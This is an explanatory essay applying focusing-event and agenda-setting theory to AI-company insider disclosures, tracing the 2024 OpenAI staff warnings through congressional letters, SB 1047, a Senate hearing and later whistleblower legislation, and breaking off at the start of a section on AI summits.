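# Insider Disclosures as Focusing Events in AI Governance

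## What a focusing event is and how to test a disclosure

Agenda-setting is the process by which a few problems gain serious government attention while most do not. A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event, such as an oil spill or an air crash, that raises a problem on the agenda because officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. An insider disclosure is a public warning, testimony or release of documents by a current or former employee about the organisation's work. Insiders in the tobacco, pharmaceutical, nuclear power and social media industries have made such disclosures. Since 2023, staff of AI companies have also made them, sometimes shortly before a hearing, a vote or an international summit.

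A disclosure may not affect government the way an oil spill does, because there is no visible damage and the person making the disclosure can choose the day. Testing whether a particular disclosure was a focusing event requires a definition strict enough to exclude some cases and a way to measure what changed.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon defines the governmental agenda as the problems that decision-makers are paying some serious attention to at a given time. The decision agenda is the shorter list of problems up for an active decision. Few problems reach either list, and severity alone does not determine which ones do. Cairney's textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) gives the example of poverty, which became a public issue in the 1960s although conditions had not worsened. People had stopped seeing it as private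 misfortune and begun to see it as something government could fix.

### Three streams and a short window

Kingdon built his account from interviews with people working on health care and transport policy in the United States. He described three streams of activity that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government ought to deal with. They may notice it through an indicator such as the unemployment rate, through feedback on an existing programme, or through a focusing event. The policy stream holds the proposals that experts, officials and advocates draft, often for years before anybody in power wants them. The politics stream covers elections, the balance of parties, the demands of interest groups and politicians' sense of the national mood.

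A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political climate come together, so that action is possible. Somebody still has to join them. Kingdon called that person a policy entrepreneur: someone who invests time and reputation in attaching a problem to a favoured proposal. After a disaster, the entrepreneur argues that the disaster would not have happened, or would have done less harm, had the government already adopted the proposal. According to Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, everyone involved knows that the window will soon close. Advocates of change therefore hurry, and their opponents play for time. (Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, has done more than anyone to turn Kingdon's idea into something researchers can measure.)

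What government does after an event depends heavily on which proposals were already available. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act, which followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years, and Congress passed it long before the official commission reported on the causes of the attacks. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded prevention programmes. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security, which were among the few things it had the power to enact. An insider who warns about one danger may therefore help to pass a law that addresses a different one.

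*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, describes a later model that splits the window in two. An agenda window produces a proposal, and a separate decision window determines whether it passes. Vetoes, party numbers and bargaining matter mostly in the decision window, so a disclosure could bring a subject to legislators' attention without affecting the vote.

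### Birkland's narrower definition

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for three different things: a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, and the personal experience of a policy maker. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the cost of high-tech medicine when people were already uneasy about medical bills. Birkland thinks this definition is too broad and would drop symbols and personal experience, because only a crisis or disaster happens at a particular time and place. Campaigners make and spread symbols all the time, and a legislator's own illness or bereavement is part of that legislator's personal history.

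Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, had already set out a tighter version from his study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It has five attributes, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, later used as a checklist:

- The event is sudden.
- It is relatively rare. Birkland suspects that events which become frequent stop working as focusing events at all.
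- It does harm, or it reveals "the possibility of future harms".
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest. Air crashes draw far more attention than road accidents partly for this reason, although flying is statistically safer, because the deaths come all at once and in one spot.
- Policy makers and the public learn of it virtually simultaneously.

The student paper *Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005) summarises Birkland's reasons for thinking these attributes matter. Attention to a problem tends to be negative, which hurts whoever runs the current policy. A sudden event also leaves those people little time to frame it in their favour, so they lose an advantage they normally have. A vivid event helps advocacy groups recruit and campaign.

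An event with all five attributes is still only a potential focusing event. Some large disasters change nothing, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will lead to change. Birkland acknowledges that his theory explains events in retrospect, since he judges how focal an event was by its effects, typically over the following two years. Signé reports Birkland's finding that the effect depends on how much interest the subject already had, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event.

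### The Exxon Valdez

The standard example is the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska. The accident was sudden, and its harm was visible and concentrated, with oil on birds, sea mammals and rocky beaches in a place that Americans thought of as untouched wilderness. Officials and the public learned of it at the same time, because television could by then broadcast live pictures from the site across the country. Birkland doubts that the same spill would have been as influential twenty years earlier. Oil spills were not rare, but the setting did much to distinguish this one. He suggests that a spill in an already industrialised area would have looked like one more in a long series.

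Kingdon's streams explain how the spill led to legislation. Oil spill bills had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years, so the proposals already existed. The spill supplied the problem, and public outrage changed the politics. In 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which, according to DeLeo and colleagues, substantially changed the rules for preventing and responding to spills.

After the spill, members of environmental groups also became more likely to testify before congressional committees and to mention particular spills by name. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general and avoided linking them to the Exxon Valdez. Mowl adds that Exxon first blamed ice and then the captain, while its critics blamed the company for putting an incompetent captain in charge. A focusing event starts an argument about causes, and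 its effect on policy depends partly on who wins that argument.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, part of the reactor fuel melted, but there was no visible damage and by all accounts nobody died. The nuclear industry was much more willing to appear before Congress than the oil industry was a decade later, and it described the accident as a success for its layered safety systems. According to Birkland, the accident's results were less concrete than the oil spill's because its effects were intangible and opinion on nuclear power had already hardened.

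### Where a disclosure fits badly

Most disclosures look more like Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez, because an insider's memo or testimony reveals a possible harm without causing any. They can still fit the definition of a focusing event, since revealing the possibility of future harm is enough. But because there is no damage, a company can easily reply that an employee's objection shows its internal debate working, much as the nuclear industry said after Three Mile Island that its backup systems had worked.

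Timing is a more serious obstacle to counting a disclosure as a focusing event. Birkland says the term usually means an unexpected event outside the control of the major actors in the field. He excludes protest rallies, for example, because their organisers can plan them for advantage. An insider who times a resignation to influence a committee vote is doing much the same thing. The best counter-argument is that a single engineer is hardly a major actor, and that the disclosure surprised the company, the committee and the public. That argument is strong when a reporter obtains a document and publishes it without warning, but weak when a former employee works with lawyers, a publicist and an advocacy group that has a bill to promote.

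Because insiders can choose when to disclose, the effect of a disclosure is also hard to measure. They will choose a time when officials are already paying attention. If disclosures cluster at such times, attention will be high after them even if none of them raised it.

Disclosures can also be tested for novelty. Birkland argues that an event adds information to a policy debate only if the information is new and bears on causes or on measures that might have limited the harm. Many disclosures repeat what specialists have said for years, with a name and a job title attached. This counts against calling them focusing events in Birkland's sense, but not in Kingdon's looser sense, because symbols catch on by condensing what people already half believe. Birkland softens his position a little in his 2019 paper, where he concedes that large events themselves become symbols and that advocates then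 give them whatever meaning suits their goals.

A disclosure can meet the simultaneity condition even though the company knew first, because the definition compares only when policy makers and the public learn of the event. A disclosure in a newspaper meets the condition because it reaches both groups at once, but one that the employee took to a regulator or congressional staff months earlier does not.

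Even if a disclosure is a poor example of a focusing event, it can provide evidence of who is to blame, which events usually leave in dispute. DeLeo and colleagues note that when harm looks unforeseeable, the people responsible can blame chance instead of human failing. That can be much harder if an employee produces a document showing that managers knew of the danger. Cairney, drawing on the political scientist Deborah Stone, describes how such stories about cause and blame have changed policy before. On road safety, for instance, blame moved from careless drivers to car manufacturers, and policy changed with it.

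In 2021, DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, tried to extend the theory to another awkward case, the COVID-19 pandemic, which many commentators were calling a focusing event. The pandemic was rare and harmful, as the list requires, but it was not sudden, because weeks passed between the first cases in China and spread inside the United States. It was also not confined to one place, and American health officials knew about the virus at least a week before the general public did. Yet it dominated the agendas of Congress and the press more than any other outbreak since 1995, and Congress enacted eleven laws in response between March and August 2020.

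They argued that indicators, which build up slowly, and focusing events, which strike suddenly, are two ends of a continuum, and they did not reclassify the pandemic as a focusing event. They then sorted crises by how fast the signs accumulate and how long the crisis lasts. A fast and short crisis is the classic focusing event. A fast and long one, like the pandemic, can open several policy windows, though the laws passed during it tend to relieve immediate suffering and do little to prevent a repeat. They also cited research suggesting that one-off events usually fail to open windows, and that accumulated experience opens them instead.

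A run of warnings from employees at several companies might act like a fast-accumulating indicator, with no single warning responsible for the result. Kingdon made a similar point about plane crashes that come close together, since people can dismiss one as a fluke but not two. But if a series of resignations counts as a focusing event whenever attention rises, the term no longer excludes anything. It is reasonable to treat a disclosure as a potential focusing event, use Birkland's attributes to identify its likely weaknesses, and judge whether it qualifies by its measured effects, since the pandemic lacked most of those attributes and still took over the agenda.

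### Windows that open on a known date

Kingdon recognized that some policy windows are predictable. Some laws, for example, expire on a schedule, and their renewal is a chance to rewrite them. Building on Kingdon's work, Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, distinguished four types of window by whether they come from politics or from a problem, and by how far fixed procedure governs them. The right-hand column applies his types to disclosures.

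| Type of window | What opens it | What a disclosure would look like there |
|---|---|---|
| Routine political | A fixed procedure, such as an election, a budget or the renewal of a law | The insider speaks a few days before a vote that was already on the calendar |
| Discretionary political | A politician's own decision to take up an issue | A committee chair calls a hearing because of what the insider said |
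| Spillover problem | A related issue that is already under debate | Legislators attach the insider's warning to a bill on a neighbouring subject |
| Random problem | A crisis or accident | A leak appears in a quiet week and officials have to react |

Howlett then tested the idea on Canada by counting how often members of the federal parliament mentioned six issues between 1977 and 1992: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse and capital punishment. All six counts moved in cycles of several months to two and a half years, whereas they should have varied randomly if random shocks drove the agenda. Mentions of every issue rose around the speech from the throne, which opens a parliamentary session, and mentions of the six together clustered around elections. Native affairs and the constitution rose and fell together, which is what spillover would produce. Press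 coverage clearly ran ahead of Parliament only on capital punishment, by about two months. Howlett concluded that scheduled windows are common, discretionary ones infrequent and random ones rare.

That last conclusion needs some caution because the study covered only six issues and many of the correlations were weak. A test for regular cycles across fifteen years is also poorly suited to detecting a single shock, since a disaster can still interrupt a debate that mostly follows the calendar. The study does establish that legislatures talk more about almost everything at certain points in the year, so attention measured just after a disclosure timed to a hearing will include some of that ordinary rise.

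Insiders have a strategic reason to time a disclosure to a scheduled vote, apart from any wish for publicity. Opponents of change usually win by waiting until the pressure to act eases, and a fixed vote makes waiting impossible or at least more awkward. The disclosure may then change how members vote or what amendments they offer while adding little to the volume of news. For disclosures timed this way, the content of the proceedings is therefore often better evidence of an effect than the number of proceedings.

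### Why some fields stay quiet for decades

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why policy in most fields barely changes for years and then shifts all at once. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. As Cairney explains it, the cause is that senior politicians can pay attention to only one or a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities of officials and interest groups that work out of public view.

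Such a community holds a policy monopoly when it controls both the institution that makes the decisions and the way people understand the subject, which Baumgartner and Jones call the policy image. Its members have good reason to present the subject as dull, technical or mostly solved, because that keeps outsiders away. Change comes when that image breaks down. Excluded groups look for a friendlier venue, meaning another body with the power to decide, such as a court, a different committee or a state government. New people bring new ways of seeing the problem, which draw in more people. In the 1960s, environmental groups that kept losing with a federal regulator took their case to members of Congress who had not been involved. In 1969, Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which opened the courts to these groups.

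A disclosure can do more than draw attention to an issue. When one of the technicians disputes the official account, it is hard to maintain that the matter is too technical for outsiders. Cairney notes that efforts to widen a conflict work best where scientists inside the field already disagree in public and coverage has already turned negative. An insider disclosure can help create that public disagreement. It also gives a legislative committee a witness whom the industry cannot easily call ignorant.

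Baumgartner and Jones also warn against giving single events too much credit. They found that the old alliance of the Atomic Energy Commission and its congressional committee had already collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the expansion of nuclear power in the United States. A dramatic event can happen in the middle of a change and be credited with causing it. The Exxon Valdez spill may have received some of its credit this way, since crises sometimes dramatise a problem that was already gaining attention.

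### The fading of attention

In 1972 Anthony Downs, writing about the environment, described what usually happens next. He called it the issue-attention cycle, and it has five stages:

1. A problem exists and alarms experts, but the public takes little notice.
2. The public discovers it with alarm, and with enthusiasm for a quick solution.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, in money or in changed habits.
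4. Interest gradually declines as people grow discouraged and another issue enters its second stage.
5. The problem sits in a kind of limbo, with brief returns of interest.

The actual condition need not improve or worsen at any point. Cairney stresses this because it means a fall in attention doesn't show that anyone has fixed the problem.

Downs was pessimistic about the link between attention and policy, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that he never made clear whether the third stage, when people realise what solving the problem would cost, comes before or after government acts. If it comes before, the surge of attention may pass and leave nothing. If Congress legislates first, the surge will already have produced agencies, with budgets, staff and clients who will defend them when interest declines. To see which happens more often,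 they recorded every creation, replacement and abolition of a US federal organisation that they could find from 1933 to 1982, a total of 2,071 events. In most policy areas, this activity had a clear peak and afterwards stayed above its earlier level.

They also distinguished three outcomes for a body created by a surge of interest. Government may keep it with the same task, abolish it, or replace it with a successor aimed at a similar problem. Replacement was typical. Searching only for the original name can miss a successor, so a new office that disappears from the records after two years has not necessarily failed.

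Birkland accepts most of Downs's account, especially the moment of alarmed discovery, which a focusing event can trigger. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the two differ in that Downs expected interest to fade as costs became clear, while Birkland argues that an event can produce lasting institutional change. His main example is the law on oil spills.

### Four questions for any disclosure

Taken together, these theories suggest that four things have to be known about a disclosure before anyone can call it a focusing event.

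*What rose, and by how much?* At least one of the measures must come from inside government. The usual ones are the numbers of hearings, witnesses and bills introduced, and mentions of the subject in the Congressional Record, which covers what members say on the floor. DeLeo and colleagues paired the Congressional Record with counts of *New York Times* stories with a search term in the headline or opening paragraph. They counted by quarter because Congress takes recesses. In *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart studied only Belgium, using weekly parliamentary questions and daily records from nine news outlets.

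Each measure has a weakness. A bill takes its sponsor almost no effort to introduce, and most never pass. Hearings depend on what a committee chair wants. News volume is easy to count, but in Howlett's Canadian data it seldom led parliament's attention. Polls, such as Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, capture public concern, which can be high while officials do nothing. Social media is even less reliable. In research on AI policy that Signé reviews, public attention influenced the congressional agenda when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics. The choice of cases can also bias the results. Birkland admits that disaster scholars tend to study fields where disasters are known to matter. The bias is worse with disclosures, because people mostly remember insiders when something happened after they spoke out.

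*Was the occasion already on the calendar?* If the committee announced its hearing before the disclosure, or the old law was already due to expire, the hearing is not an effect of the disclosure. A change in the witness list, new questions, an amendment, or a vote that differed from an earlier count might still be effects. Comparing the hearing with a similar one that no insider disclosure preceded helps separate the usual rise in attention from any additional rise. The Exxon Valdez oil spill doesn't raise this problem because it was an accident.

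*What else happened in the same weeks?* Focusing events can overlap. Anthrax attacks followed September 11 within weeks, and the two together frightened people more than either might have alone. Disclosures rarely happen in isolation either. A product launch, accident, court case or election may fall in the same month, and other campaigners may have been trying to persuade the same legislators for a year. Often the event that raised attention also persuaded the insider to speak, so the disclosure and the rise in attention have a common cause. The simplest check is to plot the measure of attention for several months before the disclosure and see whether it was already rising.

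*What was left after attention fell?* A lasting output is a law, rule, office, duty or committee that still operates after news coverage has faded. A senator's letter or a bill that died in committee does not qualify. Some new laws also change little. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes, and Peters and Hogwood concede that a reorganisation can change the organisation chart while the work stays the same. So it also matters whether the output addresses the danger the insider described. Birkland's two years are a fair period to wait before judging this, and the disclosures of autumn 2026 are still far from the end of that period.

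## OpenAI staff warnings in 2024

Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in the first half of 2024, and some of them publicly explained why. By the end of September, members of Congress had sent the company three letters, a Senate subcommittee had taken testimony from former insiders, and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that many insiders supported. Not all of this began with the warnings. A state senator had introduced SB 1047 before them, and the subcommittee had been holding hearings on AI for more than a year.

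### Leike's resignation and the exit contract

William Saunders, who had researched ways to control AI systems, resigned on February 15. When people asked why, he answered "no comment", according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a blog post about the departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had left by April 18 and said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He gave up his shares, 85 percent of his family's net worth, because keeping them meant signing a promise never to disparage the company.

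Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), also resigned in mid-May and gave his reasons in posts on X on May 17. He had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had announced his own departure a few days earlier. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted Leike's complaint that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company had launched a new model, GPT-4o, on May 13, and an international AI summit opened in Seoul on May 21.

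The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, argued that the departures were themselves a warning. He thought only a real change inside the company could explain why people who believed AI could be catastrophic had left the best place to work on the problem. He rejected the idea that the team had become obsolete, since Leike and Sutskever could have moved to equally prestigious work at OpenAI. The argument is weaker for Leike than it looked in May, because he soon joined Anthropic, a rival company, where he could continue the same research.

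While Leike's posts were in the news, a Vox reporter who had seen the contract OpenAI gave to departing staff described its terms. It forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

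OpenAI gave way within a week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised on X the next day, and he and other executives took questions from staff the following Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On May 23 the company told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, except where it was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

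The disclosure of the contract had the clearest effect of any that year. A reporter had a document, the harm fell on identifiable people, and OpenAI could fix it by deleting a few lines. Leike won no comparable concession. His complaint was about priorities, and meeting it would have meant giving safety research more computing power and slowing down products.

### The open letter and the complaint to a regulator

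On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, though Leike did not sign. Seven people signed by name, including Saunders and Kokotajlo, and six signed anonymously, four of whom still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name.

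The signatories argued that AI companies know much about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and have only weak duties to share it. They said employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements silence them. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't solve the problem, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles: no bans on criticism about risk, an anonymous channel for concerns, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

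All four were requests to companies. None asked for a statute, although the complaint about whistleblower law more or less invited one.

Some OpenAI employees also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), alleging that the company's agreements had required staff to get permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. Their letter to the SEC's chairman was dated July 1, and the *Washington Post* reported the complaint on July 13. The day before, the newspaper had reported employees' claims that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o through its safety tests. The complaint fails Birkland's simultaneity condition because the SEC received it before the public learned of it. The members of Congress who responded were mostly reacting to press coverage.

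### Three letters in eighteen days

On July 22 Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators sent Altman a letter with twelve questions (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Its first footnote lists the five reports that prompted it, from Vox's coverage of May 17 to the *Post*'s article of July 13. One of the five was about a hack of OpenAI. Four of the questions were about employees' freedom to raise concerns. Others covered cybersecurity, outside testing, and whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research.

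Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to OpenAI on August 1, almost entirely about nondisclosure agreements. He had obtained the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC and also cited the open letter of June 4 (Grassley, 2024). A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked for details of OpenAI's whistleblower hotline and of Altman's personal investments, some of them in companies that did business with OpenAI. Between July 22 and August 8, eight members of Congress from both parties wrote to OpenAI about its staff's disclosures.

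The disclosures plainly caused these letters, because the writers cite them. But a letter takes a legislator little effort, and two of the three came from people already committed to the subject. Grassley had been attacking restrictive nondisclosure agreements for over a decade and cited his own 2014 news release and two 2017 letters. Warren and Trahan's letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2024), listed three of their earlier bills to protect whistleblowers, covering COVID-19 spending, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC. In Kingdon's terms, they were policy entrepreneurs with a proposal ready, and OpenAI's contract gave them a new problem to attach it to.

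OpenAI replied to the five senators on July 31. According to NDTV, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promised to keep the 20 percent pledge and said the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, with some exceptions. He also mentioned an anonymous hotline, but it did not result from the dispute, since OpenAI had opened it in March, two months earlier.

### SB 1047 and the governor's deadline

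State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature on February 7, eight days before Saunders resigned. The bill would have made the developers of the most expensive AI models test them for dangerous capabilities and adopt safeguards. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions*, it would also have forbidden developers to stop employees from taking evidence of critical risks to the state's Attorney General or Labor Commissioner, or to punish them for doing so.

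OpenAI opposed the bill in August. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) replied with a letter to California's leaders, accusing the company of fearmongering. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. Citing their own exit contracts, they wrote that OpenAI could not ask the public to trust its voluntary disclosures after threatening to take millions of dollars from staff who criticised it.

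The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, had until September 30 to sign or veto it. On September 9, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, as Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported. The statement is an almost pure case of a disclosure timed to a scheduled window, since one man would make the decision by a fixed date. The signatories gave their job titles and a judgement about future risks, but revealed no new facts about any company. By Birkland's test of novelty the statement added little, though it did show that disagreement inside the industry went well beyond a few people who had quit.

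Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public false confidence about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He still accepted much of the case for regulation. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) reports that he said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he credited the bill with having "magnified the conversation" about AI threats and promised to work with legislators and academics on a replacement.

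The insiders had little visible effect on this bill. They did not start it, and the employees' statement came after both chambers had passed it. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote before the final votes, but there is no evidence that they changed any. Signé's distinction between an agenda window and a decision window fits the case well, because the proposal drew wide attention but one official vetoed it.

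### The hearing of September 17

Twelve days before the veto, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. No law or procedure required the hearing, so it was a discretionary political window in Howlett's scheme.

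The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. The series had started in May 2023 with Altman as a witness, and the insiders' hearing kept to its pace of about one every three months. Among committees more broadly, interest had if anything peaked earlier. The full Judiciary Committee and its subcommittees had already held five AI hearings by July 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). The warnings did not produce an identifiable extra hearing. They probably did shape the theme and the choice of witnesses, although only Saunders had signed the June letter. Of the other witnesses, Helen Toner had left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, David Evan Harris had left Meta in 2023, and Margaret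 Mitchell had worked at Google and was now at the AI company Hugging Face.

Saunders testified that a company could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most economically valuable work better than people, in as little as three years. Later, in the transcript that Hendrix (2024) published in *Transcript*, he put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 percent or more. He did not explain how he reached the figure. He also said, based on what he had seen himself, that for long periods flaws in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

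Toner was more careful. Hawley read her a passage from Altman's Senate testimony about OpenAI's extensive testing and independent audits, and asked if it was accurate. She said one could accurately describe the company that way, and that the real questions were how much testing is enough and who decides. When he asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research advanced. Her main example of a failed safeguard, which the press had already reported, was Microsoft's release of GPT-4 to users in India without approval from the joint safety board.

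Mitchell said that safety staff get fewer promotions because nobody can point to a disaster that did not happen. Harris repeated an industry story in which regulators are a bear chasing the technology companies, and each company only needs to outrun the slowest.

The witnesses asked for overlapping things. Saunders wanted outside testing before and after release, with shared results, an independent oversight body, and legal protection and a clear point of contact for whistleblowers. He attached the June letter to his written testimony (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*), which put it on the Senate record. Toner listed six measures:

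- transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems
- research on measuring AI and making it safe
- a market of independent auditors
- stronger whistleblower protection
- more technical expertise in government
- clearer liability for harm

Harris favoured licensing, liability and hard-to-remove labels on AI-generated content. Mitchell asked for research funding and for rules on documentation and disclosure, and she too backed whistleblowers.

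In the exchange on whistleblowing, Saunders described the exit contract and said that protection should cover suspected risks to society as well as suspected crimes. Mitchell wanted an agency that employees could call for advice. Toner said existing law falls short because few rules govern AI development, so the worrying practices are mostly legal. Employees therefore have to guess whether a safety problem is enough of a financial issue for the SEC to protect them. Blumenthal agreed that a strict reading of whistleblower law might not cover a company's failure to build in safety features.

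Much of the rest of the hearing was about other topics. Amy Klobuchar promoted her bills on election deepfakes, Marsha Blackburn argued for a federal privacy law, and Blumenthal spent a long stretch on AI-generated images of child abuse. Senators used the occasion to advance proposals they already had, as Kingdon's account would lead one to expect. Blumenthal also said that the text of his and Hawley's licensing framework would be ready very soon. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* noted that several AI bills were awaiting floor votes and that Congress had not yet passed any.

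### The whistleblower bills

The request for whistleblower protection went furthest. On May 15, 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate with Chris Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Schatz. Grassley and Schatz had written to OpenAI in the summer of 2024, and Blackburn, Klobuchar and Hawley had questioned the witnesses that September. The sponsors' stated reason for the bill was nearly the same as the complaint of May 2024, that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government (Senator Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

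The bill would also close the gap that Toner described by protecting contractors and current and former employees who report a failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, explains that they would need only to act in good faith, without having to prove that anyone broke a law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay.

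The bill has not advanced since. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee by then, but the Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the May 2025 referral as the latest action. House Democrats were writing to OpenAI about whistleblowers again in October 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

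California moved faster. Early in 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which at first combined whistleblower protection with a plan for a public computing cluster. In June a group of experts that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its report, and Wiener then amended SB 53 to require developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

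SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The law covers about half of what the signatories wanted in their June 2024 letter.

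| Request in the June 2024 letter | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No bans on criticism about risk, and no loss of vested equity for it | Developers may not use contracts or retaliation to stop covered employees reporting to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with directors every quarter; there is no independent body |
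| Freedom to raise concerns with the public | No protection |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information when other routes fail | No protection |

The law would not cover Leike's posts on X or the June letter. Nobody yet knows how many employees have used the law, because the Attorney General's first annual summary of reports is not due until 2027.

### Failure or slow success

There is good evidence for calling the insiders' campaign a failure. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that they backed in the largest numbers. OpenAI dissolved the team whose treatment Leike had protested. No federal law requires the outside testing, licensing or oversight body that witnesses asked for in September 2024. On this view, the warnings produced letters, another hearing in an existing series, and sympathetic remarks from Newsom before his veto.

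SB 1047 is a poor measure of what the insiders achieved. Wiener wrote it without them, the legislature might have passed it without them, and Newsom objected mainly to the size of the models it covered. Its fate also looks different after SB 53, which is the kind of successor Peters and Hogwood found typical, a thinner replacement with publication and reporting duties where SB 1047 had safety obligations that the state could enforce in court.

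The argument that the disclosures succeeded slowly rests on whistleblower protection. The same people were involved in the letters, the hearing and the sponsorship of a bill, and the sponsors cite the contract dispute as their reason. The link to SB 53 is weaker. SB 1047 already contained whistleblower clauses, so the insiders did not give Wiener the idea, and Newsom had his own promise to keep. Whistleblower protection was also easy for all sides to accept because legislators could copy it from other industries, members of both parties liked it, and it cost developers far less than mandatory testing would have.

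The warnings are still better described as a slow success, though a limited one. The only evidence insiders had that nobody could dismiss was their own contracts, and lawmakers acted on it. On the dangers of the technology, insiders mostly offered judgement, and lawmakers listened but did little. The two years usually allowed for judging an event's effects ended in May 2026. By then the California law had been in force for more than four months, and the federal bill had spent a year in committee.

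## Insider criticism around the AI summits

Between November 2023 and July 2026, governments met five times to discuss AI: at summits in Bletchley Park, England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Shortly before each of the four summits, someone who worked or had worked at an AI company spoke out. Each summit was a scheduled policy window. The host published plans beforehand and the meeting ended with a text, so readers can compare the insiders' statements with both.

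### Hinton, the extinction statement and the first summit

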